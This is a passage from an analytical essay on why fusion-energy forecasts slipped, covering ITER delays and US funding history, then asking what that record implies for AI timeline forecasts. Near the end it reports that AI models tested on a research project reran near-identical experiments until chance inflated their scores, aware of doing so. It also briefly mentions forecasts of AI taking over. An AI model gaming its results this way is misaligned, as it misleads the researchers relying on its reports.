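ITER has had seven partners and far more money, but its dates have slipped too. Lack of money did delay it early on. In 1997 the design was estimated to cost $11.4 billion, and the partners could not agree to build it, for reasons that Dean calls mostly financial. They settled on a cheaper design, whose official schedules have changed as follows.

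| Plan | First operation | Deuterium and tritium | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2020 | Not given | About $5 billion |
| As of 2012 | After construction, due to end in about 2022 | Gain of 10 in 2028 or 2029 | Not given |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | More than $22 billion by 2024 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | Another €5 billion |

The first row and the $22 billion figure come from TechSpot, a technology news site, and the second row comes from the MIT researchers. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* gives the 2035 date, and Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* gives the latest schedule. ITER's director, Pietro Barabaschi, would not name a total cost. The total is hard to calculate because the partners contribute finished parts instead of cash.

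European figures show the same trend. In 2018, auditors reported that construction costs had risen by more than €5 billion (82%) since 2010 and that the project was 15 years late (Research Professional News, *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns*, 2018). By October 2025, they estimated Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before (Feore, *Brussels bets on fusion power*, 2026).

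The size of ITER's latest delay depends on the milestone. First operation moved back by nine years, but the start of deuterium-tritium operation moved by only four. This is because the 2025 date was for a brief test of an incomplete machine, while the 2034 date is for one that can begin real research. According to ITER (2024), managers decided to install more of the parts first because some of them, such as the shield blocks that protect the vessel, would not have been ready before 2025 anyway.

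ITER's *Press conference* attributes the delay mainly to the pandemic, which slowed factories and inspections, and to repairs of key components. Günter (2024), in *The implications of the new ITER schedule*, adds that the planning had been too optimistic for the first machine of its kind, which Barabaschi also acknowledged. In early 2022, the French nuclear regulator briefly stopped assembly over concerns about radiation shielding. The managers replaced the planned beryllium wall with a tungsten one, at considerable extra cost, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

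Politicians and auditors have been harsher about the management. In 2016 a European Parliament committee unanimously refused to recommend approving ITER's accounts, citing cost overruns, delays and mismanagement (EU Reporter, *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project*, 2016). More recently, auditors found that Europe's ITER agency had failed to track the legal, technical and financial risks of the new schedule (Science|Business, *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*). The official causes of the 2024 delay include neither a shortage of money nor a failure of plasma physics.

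Assembly has gone better since then. Workers installed the sixth of the vessel's nine sections almost six months ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh in late November 2026, and the last two are due by the middle of 2027, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). This progress is a good sign for the 2034 date, although the machine needs much more than a vessel.

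### Physics advanced while the dates slipped

The measured record rules out stalled science as the reason the forecasts kept slipping. The usual measure of progress is the Lawson criterion, which states how hot and dense a fuel must be, and how long it must keep its heat, for fusion to heat it faster than it cools.

Fusion fuel must be hot enough to gain energy from the charged particles that fusion produces faster than it loses energy as radiation. Both rates rise with the square of the density, so density doesn't affect the temperature required. Wurzel and Hsu calculate that a mix of deuterium and tritium must reach about 50 million degrees, even if it loses heat only as radiation.

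Above that temperature, performance depends on the fuel's density multiplied by how long it holds its heat. A tokamak holds thin fuel for a second or so, whereas a laser squeezes dense fuel for far less than a millionth of a second. Physicists often multiply density, time and temperature into a single "triple product". This is convenient but can mislead, because extra density can make up for a short time but not for a low temperature. One American experiment, MagLIF, reached a triple product that would mean breakeven in a hot tokamak, but its fuel was far too cold to break even.

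By these measures, fusion made enormous progress. Experiments in the early 1970s produced about a tenth of a watt of fusion power for a hundredth of a second. By the mid-1990s, two tokamaks had each exceeded 10 million watts, a hundred million times as much. Over the same decades, the dates in official plans moved from the 1990s to 2025 and beyond.

According to the 2025 update by Wurzel and Hsu, tokamaks have not beaten the triple product that Princeton achieved in 1996 or the gain that the Joint European Torus (JET) achieved in 1997. JET produced record amounts of energy in 2021 and 2023, but those campaigns were aimed at longer pulses and preparation for ITER, not at higher gain. Laser fusion kept improving, and Livermore's record gain nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025.

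Tokamak performance climbed while governments were building bigger tokamaks and levelled off when they stopped, but performance kept rising at the laser laboratory, which had a new machine. This pattern supports the forecasts' defenders. However, progress in physics alone could not have kept a plant on schedule. The 1976 planners listed 21 elements that a demonstration plant would need. Only four were physics, and the other 17 included materials, tritium handling, maintenance and cost. In 2012 the MIT researchers still counted several of these 17 among fusion's unsolved problems.

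### How much of the slippage money explains

A lack of funding explains little about the earliest missed dates. Bhabha expected fusion energy by 1975 without specifying a budget, and Dean admits that plasma proved much harder to contain than physicists had hoped. The American plant missed its 1998 date because the money for it was never provided, but funding explains much less about projects that did receive it.

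| Missed date | Slip by late 2026 | Money | Physics | Engineering | Management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion energy by 1975 | More than 50 years | Minor at first | Main cause at first | Barely tested | Minor |
| Demonstration plant by 1998 | More than 28 years | Main cause | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Laser ignition by about 2010 | 12 years | Minor | Probably the main cause | Unclear | Possibly some |
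| ITER's deuterium-tritium start by 2035 | 4 years | Minor | None reported | Large | Large |

Even with full funding, Logic III probably would not have worked by 1998, because its cost estimates look far too low. The planners estimated $800 million for the experimental reactor of 1991 and $5.5 billion for all construction up to and including the demonstration plant. ITER's reported cost of $22 billion is roughly $4.6 billion in 1978 dollars. ITER will produce no electricity, yet it has cost more than four-fifths of what the planners allowed for the entire series. Building it as an international project with seven partners made it more expensive, but that can hardly account for the whole difference.

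The schedule was also very tight. Construction was due to begin on the experimental reactor in 1985 and on the demonstration plant in 1991, in each case the same year the previous machine was due to start up. Loarte says new machines need 10 to 15 years to approach their best performance, so the designers of each machine would have had almost no results from the one before. Extra money can pay for overlapping projects, but it can't produce those results early, and the planners noted that a faster pace could increase the risk.

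Delays in fusion projects that were funded give a rough estimate of how late Logic III might have been with full funding. The National Ignition Facility took 18 years from 2004 to do what Dean then expected in six, three times as long. ITER's 2016 schedule allowed 19 years until deuterium-tritium operation, and the current schedule allows 23, about 1.2 times as long so far. If Logic III's planned 22 years, from 1976 to 1998, had stretched by the same factors, its demonstration plant would have started up between about 2003 and 2042. Two projects are too few for a reliable estimate, and ITER may be delayed again. But on these figures, full funding might have produced a plant decades earlier than the dates now forecast, or hardly any earlier.

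## How did funders react when the dates slipped?

The US Congress spent more on fusion when the forecast dates slipped in the 1970s, but less when they slipped again in the 1980s and 1990s. The American record is a good place to look for why, because congressional committees published their reasons along with the budgets.

### More money in an energy crisis

In 1970 the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran the American programme, told Congress that it would prove magnetic fusion scientifically feasible by 1980. In 1973 it expected breakeven in the late 1970s. By 1979 officials had moved the breakeven date to the mid-1980s, and the date for laser fusion had slipped from 1978 to between 1984 and 1988. The General Accounting Office's *Fusion: A Possible Option for Solving Long-Term Energy Problems* (1979) lists these slips.

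Budgets rose quickly over the same years. Rowberg (2000), in *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*, traces funding for magnetic fusion from 1951 to 2000. Between 1973 and 1977, that funding grew more than fivefold after inflation.

| Fiscal year | Budget | In 2000 dollars | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973 | $40 million | $144 million | Last budget before the oil embargo |
| 1977 | $312 million | $815 million | Peak after inflation |
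| 1984 | $471 million | $739 million | Peak in cash |
| 1991 | $275 million | $336 million | |
| 1995 | $373 million | $411 million | |
| 1996 | $244 million | $263 million | |
| 1997 | $233 million | $246 million | |
| 2000 | $250 million | $250 million | |

The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74 had made a new source of energy look urgent, even one decades away. In 1974 the commission moved its date for a demonstration plant from the mid-1990s to the late 1990s. The congressional committee in charge of atomic energy responded by authorising more money and ordering faster work. Two years later, after the administration chose a slower pace, officials moved the date again, to between 2005 and 2010. The committee called this slippage "unacceptable" and again added funds.

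The auditors thought that announcements of possible breakthroughs had also helped raise the budgets. They asked the Department of Energy, which had taken over the programme, to stop overstating fusion's prospects and to describe it as a long-term option with unknown commercial potential. The department agreed that fusion was a long-term option, but wanted the description to mention the large potential benefits.

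Congress passed the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act a year later, and President Carter signed it in October 1980. The act set target dates of 1990 for a large engineering machine and 2000 for a demonstration plant. Dean describes it as a "$20 billion, 20-year" effort. The department estimated that a plant by 2000 would cost less, $11.9 billion in 1981 dollars, but even that required up to $700 million a year.

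The Act authorised the programme but did not supply this money, which had to be appropriated each year. Congress appropriated $394 million for 1981 and $456 million for 1982. Adjusted for inflation, the budget had peaked in 1977, three years before Congress adopted its most ambitious fusion timetable.

### The cuts of the 1980s

Rowberg's figures show magnetic fusion's decline starting around 1984, although Dean writes that it had been on a "downhill slide since 1980". President Reagan's first budget raised the request for fusion from $396 million to $460 million and cut the request for renewable energy research from $654 million to $242 million. His administration wanted companies to pay for technologies close to market but was willing to keep funding basic research.

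The decline began with the 1985 budget. Reagan requested $483 million and Congress cut $43 million, according to Physics Today's *Congress cuts magnetic fusion budget, so DOE orders cutbacks* (1984). The House Appropriations Committee complained that fusion was "somewhat earlier in its development cycle" than experts had predicted ten years before. It also noted that the energy secretary now put commercial fusion 40 to 50 years away, and worried about funding it for that long. The next year the White House itself requested only $390 million. By 1991 the budget, adjusted for inflation, was less than half its 1984 level.

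Managers protected the tokamak at the expense of other designs. In 1979 tokamaks received about 65% of magnetic fusion funding. Another 15% went to the main backup, the magnetic mirror, a straight tube with strong magnetic fields at the ends that push the plasma back in. The 1985 cuts included $9 million from the big Princeton tokamak, $15 million from a very large mirror machine under construction at Livermore, and $12 million from engineering and design studies. Officials also expected to close the Elmo Bumpy Torus at Oak Ridge, once the best-funded alternative after the mirror.

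The Livermore machine had cost $372 million by the time workers finished it in 1986, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion*. The government shut it down on the day of its dedication that February, and nobody ever turned it on (Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility*).

By early 1995, alternatives to the tokamak received only about 4% of the fusion budget. The Department of Energy's *FY 1996 Congressional Budget Request* says that "budget realities" had forced the programme to pick a single design, and that officials had evaluated as many as thirty designs and dropped them for "objective technical reasons". Both explanations may be true, since Europe and Japan also thought the tokamak was the best candidate. But they kept funding other designs, so a lack of money probably explains why the Americans cut the other designs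 so deeply.

The narrowing also divided the field. Many scientists thought a tokamak power plant would be too complicated and expensive, and Dean recounts that in the early 1990s they staged a "revolt, of sorts". The revolt slowed the tokamak work further and won a little money for other designs. Congress sided with them in 1995 and told the department to give more attention to alternatives.

### From a target date to no date

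In September 1990, the government's Fusion Policy Advisory Committee proposed a demonstration plant by 2025 and estimated that the plan needed about $1 billion a year, including the military's laser programme. In the committee's *Final Report* (1990), its chairman, Guyford Stever, warned that without the first increases fusion would remain "only a research effort without reasonably-timed energy objectives". Congress cut the magnetic fusion budget by 17% for the fiscal year that began the week after the report. The Department of Energy adopted the 2025 target anyway and kept it until 1995.

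In July 1995 a presidential panel judged that $320 million a year was the least the country could responsibly spend to keep fusion moving towards a power plant. The panel also tried to design a programme for $200 million and concluded that "this cannot be done", AIP reported. Congress then cut the budget below the panel's minimum, from $365 million in 1995 to $244 million in 1996 and $225 million in 1997, by Dean's count. Rowberg describes the 1996 cut as 40%, though the budget table in the same study shows a cut of about a third.

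Politicians had little patience. At a hearing in March 1996, subcommittee chairman Dana Rohrabacher attacked a "40-year, $14 billion" programme that he said ignored budget realities, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Congressional Hearing on Restructured Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996).

Congress had told the department to stop working to a schedule and concentrate on the underlying science. The new programme had no target date for a demonstration plant, and the department removed most industry members from its fusion advisory committee. Congress also moved fusion from the government's energy account to its science account. White House budget officials at first took this as a reason to remove all the remaining engineering. They relented, but Dean called what was left in 2004 a "skeleton". The new roadmap that fusion scientists drew up in about 1998 had no timetable.

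The Princeton tokamak closed on 4 April 1997 because of the budget cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Officials Pull Plug on Key Fusion Reactor* (1997). Government advisers had protested that the country was ending work on a $1 billion machine, during a period of "extraordinary scientific productivity", for lack of about $25 million (American Institute of Physics' *Fusion Energy Advisory Committee Report* (1996)). But the department's 1996 budget request, written before the big cuts, already planned to run the machine only through most of 1995 and then build a successor on the same site. The cuts cancelled the successor, so the tokamak ran longer than planned but was not replaced.

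Congress then ordered the department to leave ITER, which it did in 1998. AIP reported at the time that the project was expensive, that no partner was keen to host it, and that some physicists doubted the design would reach its goal of a self-sustaining reaction. Members of Congress also questioned whether the tokamak was the most promising design, which was the rebels' argument.

With no target dates to miss, the fusion programme had a few quieter years. Its budget held at around $230 million and rose to $250 million in 2000, more than the administration had requested. Rowberg found Congress satisfied with the new programme but considered it unstable, because progress towards a power plant would eventually require large machines that the programme could not afford.

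### What caused the cuts?

The table sets five of the slips beside the conditions of the time.

| Year | News about the dates | Conditions | Response of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Demonstration plant in the late 1990s instead of the mid-1990s | Oil embargo | More money |
| 1976 | Demonstration plant between 2005 and 2010 | Worry about energy supplies | More money |
| 1984 | Commercial power 40 to 50 years away | Cheaper oil, pressure on spending | 7% cut |
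| 1990 | Demonstration plant in 2025 | Crisis in the Middle East, pressure on spending | 17% cut |
| 1995 | 2025 target in doubt | Little worry about energy, drive to reduce the deficit | 34% cut |

Missed dates can't fully explain the cuts, because in the 1970s they brought extra money. Changes of government don't explain much either. Fusion funding did not suffer for several years after Reagan took office. The 1995 cut came after Republicans won control of Congress, and against the wishes of a Democratic president, but Democrats had controlled the House in 1984 and both chambers in 1990.

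Oil prices fit the pattern better. Rowberg finds that Congress lost its sense of urgency as prices fell from their peaks of the late 1970s, and the Fusion Policy Advisory Committee also blamed cheap and plentiful oil for the loss of interest. The exception is 1990, when Congress cut the fusion budget even though Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and the committee had cited the crisis as a reason to act. The crisis may have been too short to change anyone's plans.

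The deficit best explains the 1995 cuts to fusion funding, since Congress was cutting widely at the time. Rowberg adds that the lack of concern about energy made fusion easier to cut.

The evidence isn't enough to separate the causes of funders' reaction in 1984, because they all arrived together. The House committee cited missed predictions and the long wait. Alvin Trivelpiece, who ran the department's energy research, thought Congress was warning him that the programme had not adjusted to "the present situation in energy supplies" or to the rising cost of machines. Physics Today adds budget restraint and the White House science office's lack of interest. These are also the reasons people gave in public, and a committee that needs to save money has reason to cite a missed forecast even if the forecast didn't drive its decision.

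Dates and budgets also affected each other. Congress cut fusion partly because the plant was so far off, which was partly the result of earlier budgets being too small. The years after 1984 alone don't show whether the delays or the cuts came first. The record supports at most the claim that pressure on spending and cheaper energy determined when the cuts came, while the missed dates made fusion harder to defend.

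### Why the money came back

American public funding for fusion has only partly recovered. It reached $763 million in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fusion Energy*, and $790 million in 2025, which was about half the 1977 peak after inflation. For 2026 the administration requested $745 million (Department of Energy's *FY 2026 Fusion Energy Sciences Budget Request*), but Congress provided $806 million. For 2027 the administration has proposed cutting the department's main science research programmes by 34% but sparing fusion, according to the Association of American Universities.

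Private investors now spend far more. An industry survey of 56 fusion companies found that they raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, which brought their total to $14.24 billion (World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026)). A European Union body that tracks 77 companies had already counted €13 billion, or about $15 billion, by September 2025, more than eight times the 2020 level. American companies had about 53% of it (American Nuclear Society's *Funding growth for private fusion companies* (2025)).

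Scientific results don't explain the timing of investment well. The main result of the period was Livermore's breakeven shot in December 2022, and funding fell after it. Fusion companies raised $2.64 billion in the year to July 2025, the most since 2022 and 178% more than the year before, according to World Nuclear News' *Access to funding remains a major issue for fusion, says industry report* (2025). That implies they raised only about $950 million in the year to July 2024. Investors' general wariness of start-ups may have hidden some of the shot's effect, and laser companies have since raised large sums. But the boom had started before the shot. By June 2026, 17 fusion start-ups had each raised more than $100 million, and none had reached breakeven (The Next Web's *17 fusion startups have now raised over $100M each* (2026)).

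New forecasts arrived along with the money. It is hard to say which came first, because the companies predicting power plants in the 2030s are also seeking investment. A near date helps them raise money, which in turn makes the date more believable.

Demand for electricity best fits the latest surge in investment. American data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity, and could use up to 12% by 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service. Google, Nvidia and SoftBank, which all own or use data centres, have invested in fusion companies. Five companies now have agreements to sell power or similar commitments. These agreements are weaker evidence than the investments, since Google and Microsoft have to buy the power only if the plants produce it. Demand from data centres can't explain the first wave of investment, which came before the AI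 boom raised forecasts of electricity use.

If demand is the main cause, present funding resembles that of the 1970s and could fall for the same reason if electricity becomes plentiful. The government has at least changed how it pays some companies. In one programme, the department agrees on technical milestones with each company and pays only after verifying that the company has reached one.

### What a research planner can use

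Planners under pressure tend to put their money into the leading approach, and fusion shows why they should hesitate. In the early 1960s Congress twice told the Atomic Energy Commission to choose among its five designs. The commission refused, saying it was too early to tell. The breakthrough then came from the Soviet T-3 tokamak, and the Americans quickly converted their programme on the stellarator, another doughnut-shaped design, to tokamaks. If the commission had dropped the stellarator, the switch would have been slower. A planner could protect this flexibility by fixing a minimum share of funding for alternatives before any cuts, when nobody yet knows whose project will need it.

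Funders cut engineering next, because developing parts for a plant that is decades away seems pointless. Fusion engineers have long wanted a powerful source of neutrons to test which materials can survive inside a reactor. In 1984 such a project at Hanford, in Washington State, lost funding and came to depend on help from Japan. The Fusion Policy Advisory Committee asked for a neutron source in 1990. In 1995 the United States and its partners were designing one, but none had committed to building it. The budget proposal for 2027 includes seed money for a neutron source, more than forty years after the Hanford cut. Companies surveyed in 2026 listed neutron-resistant materials first among their long-term problems. Materials tests take years and can't be rushed when a plant suddenly looks close, so planners have good reason to start slow engineering work before they are sure they will need it.

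Stopping a project also wastes most of the money spent on it. Three years after the government closed Livermore's mirror machine, scientists took magnets worth $11 million from it to test parts for ITER (The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs*). The magnets were worth about 3% of the $372 million that the laboratory says the machine cost. The United States also left ITER in 1998, but was a full partner again by 2007, with an obligation to supply about 9% of the construction. It had contributed more than $2.9 billion by 2023, and the Office of Management and Budget now proposes to reduce the funding and spend the savings on domestic fusion. A planner who expects budgets to swing like this would do better with projects that produce something useful every year or two than with projects that are useless until they are finished.

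## Does the fusion record say anything about when advanced AI will arrive?

Many people expect AI to arrive late because fusion has missed its forecast dates. They point out that in both fields experts have been confident since the 1950s, the people who predict the earliest dates are often raising money, and the goal tends to change as it gets closer. Some also argue that fusion should arrive first, because physicists know the laws that govern a plasma and can calculate what a reactor needs, while nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence. They reason that if fusion is still a decade or more from a commercial plant even with that theory, AI must be further from its goal.

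### AI's own missed dates

AI researchers have also made predictions that proved too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, the same horizon that Bhabha had given fusion a decade earlier. The same year, the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would more likely than not exist before 2000. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

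In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined the 95 predictions in a database of 257 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar timeframes, and both resembled those of predictions that had already failed. If forecasters always say human-level AI is about twenty years away, the predicted date slips by a year every year, as in the fusion joke.

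Their collection has the same weakness as the one by Takeda and colleagues, because it consists of public statements, which people with no date to offer rarely make. It also ends around the time that neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, began to win image-recognition contests. People made the 95 predictions when they had little idea which method would work, so the predictions are weaker evidence about forecasts made since.

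### Dates that moved closer

The main AI forecasts have moved earlier in recent years. The longest series comes from Katja Grace and colleagues, who survey researchers with papers at the leading AI conferences. They ask when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also ask about "full automation of labour", meaning the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast for each reaches a 50% chance.

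| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Horizon (years) | Full automation of labour | Horizon (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | About 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |

Between 2016 and 2022 the first date hardly moved, while the second receded by 28 years, several times faster than fusion forecasts have receded over the long run. ChatGPT was then released, and in the next survey, about a year after the previous one, the two dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively.

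The 69-year gap between the two 2023 answers is hard to justify, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the economic deployment that full automation also requires. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The wording of the question seems to have moved the answer by decades, so the surveys are better evidence of which way expectations are shifting than of when advanced AI will arrive. The latest answers are also three years old.

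Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, revised their forecasts faster. In about five years, their estimate of the time left until artificial general intelligence (AGI) fell from about 50 years to about 5. The implied date moved from roughly 2070 to roughly 2030, or eight years earlier for each year that passed. Sarma and colleagues define AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They found a shift of this size even on questions that require skill at robotics, and they also report central estimates in the 2030s from models that extrapolate computing power.

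They argue that the signal is stronger because several independent methods agree. But the methods are probably less independent than claimed, because forecasters read one another and react to the same new models, much as fusion writers repeated one another's numbers.

Some forecasters still give wide ranges. Earlier in 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord forecast when there would be AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median was 2038, with a 10% chance that it would arrive within three years and a 10% chance that it would take more than a century.

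### One group's forecasts, later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project is the most useful case, because its members publish their revisions whether their forecasts move earlier or later. In April 2025 the group released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent in 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work, had moved his median from 2027 to 2028 before its release, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. His co-author Eli Lifland put AGI in 2031 at the time, in 2033 by July and in 2035 by November. Part of that four-year slip came from correcting the group's own model.

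The scenario was also running late, as fusion forecasts have. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

The group's forecasts then reversed direction and moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* records that in April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually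 all tasks would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029.

Their largest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is about 2 to the power of 0.8. In their most aggressive forecast from August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

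Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI accounts for the same 80% share, a pace of 1.4 implies a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central figure. Lifland and colleagues ran several extrapolations, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of them start from the recent acceleration or from what AI companies report about their own work, so if one is wrong, the others probably are too.

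The fusion record shows that one real advance can prompt an earlier forecast that turns out to be wrong. Encouraged by the T-3 tokamak, Post expected the first applications in the 1980s, about a decade sooner than Rose had forecast in 1968. The comparison is loose because the two men were forecasting different milestones.

Other forecasters changed their forecasts in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also reports many sceptics. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation if the acceleration of AI research compounds.

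| Who | When stated | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 (median) |
| The same researchers | 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 (median) |
| Ord | 2026 | Could take over the world; doubles the rate of progress | 2038 (median) |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 (target) |
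| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Companies prefer AI researchers to the best humans | 2027 (likely) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 (35–65%) |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |

### Revenue and money

A fusion company has no electricity to sell until its plant works, so it has to raise money by promising a date, whereas AI companies sell each model while they develop more advanced ones. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the leading AI companies' revenue seemed to be accelerating, mostly because of Anthropic, though Anthropic's growth might slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses revenue as one way to forecast the Automated Coder.

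Sales pay for the next model, and customers soon discover what the current one can't do. AI therefore gets the cheap, frequent tests that Turchi thinks fusion has lacked. But strong sales of coding assistants don't prove that the same methods lead to transformative AI. Revenue makes AI research less likely to run short of money the way fusion research did, but it is weaker evidence of how much research remains.

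AI companies also have far more money. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to cost at least tens of billions of dollars. AI companies have since been able to raise such sums, while all the private fusion companies together had raised $14 billion by July 2026. So an AI forecaster whose date passes will find it harder to blame a lack of funding. But progress could still slow, because it has recently relied on spending that grows every year. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in both computing power and staff to slow, which would slow progress unless AI itself compensated.

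The money also gives companies a reason to predict early dates. Amodei thought such AI would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance. A financial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, and many of the people who predict the earliest dates, including Christiano, want development to stop or slow down.

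### AI that helps to build AI

AI models now do part of the work of AI research, whereas no tokamak has ever helped to design the next one. This is the most important difference between the two fields, but the evidence conflicts on how large it is.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" by the date it had set a year earlier. Such an intern can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI judged its own success, but it did meet the date, which fusion companies have rarely done. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), OpenAI said its agents did three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers.

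OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October, its agents finished without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Success depended on the type of work. The rate was 79% for watching over training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise does not measure ability alone. The "intern" milestone was generous, since the agents still failed at most half-day tasks when left alone.

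In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) instead tested AI models on a whole research project. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 thousands of dollars' worth of computing time each and told them to invent a new training method. They compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after adjusting for the extra time its method took. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their transcripts show awareness that this would inflate their results. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training did better but still did not match it.

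Both sets of results can be true, because an assistant that completes half of the small tasks can save researchers a lot of time without being able to run a project. Whole projects are the better test for the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher, because a company can't dismiss its researchers while it still needs them to choose ideas and catch inflated results. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found a similar gap in November, when none of six models met the standard the research group Epoch AI expects of its own staff. Yet Owen and Bye also call recent progress "exceptionally fast", and since models scored far worse a year earlier, current results may be a poor guide to the year ahead.

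Even a constant speed-up would shorten the wait. Nobody knows how much work remains, but if it would take ten years at the historical pace, it would take 5 years at twice that pace, about 7 at 1.4 times, and about 9 at 1.1 times. If better AI also kept raising the pace, the work would finish sooner. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, whereas OpenAI warned that research has many potential bottlenecks and that overall progress probably won't keep up with the company's productivity figures.

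### No Lawson criterion for AI

Fusion physicists can use the Lawson criterion to measure their distance from a known target, but AI has no equivalent measure. The AI Futures Project used to rely on the "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead admit that it is unclear what time horizon an AI would need to count as an Automated Coder, or whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

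They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract 1, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and project that growth forward until the uplift is high enough for an Automated Coder. For example, an uplift of 1.5 would become 2 after one doubling and 3 after the next. The method is simple, but the forecaster still has to judge what level of uplift is enough.

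Also, leading benchmarks often stop distinguishing between the best models within two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

This lack of a target is a reason to forecast a wide range of dates, but not a reason to forecast late ones. Fusion had a target in the Lawson criterion and still fell behind schedule, because most of what a power plant needs is not plasma physics. Engineers also don't always have to wait for a theory. Steam engines had been pumping water out of mines for more than a century before Sadi Carnot worked out the theory of heat engines in 1824. So physicists' better understanding of fusion does not mean that fusion must arrive before advanced AI.

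### Flight and fission

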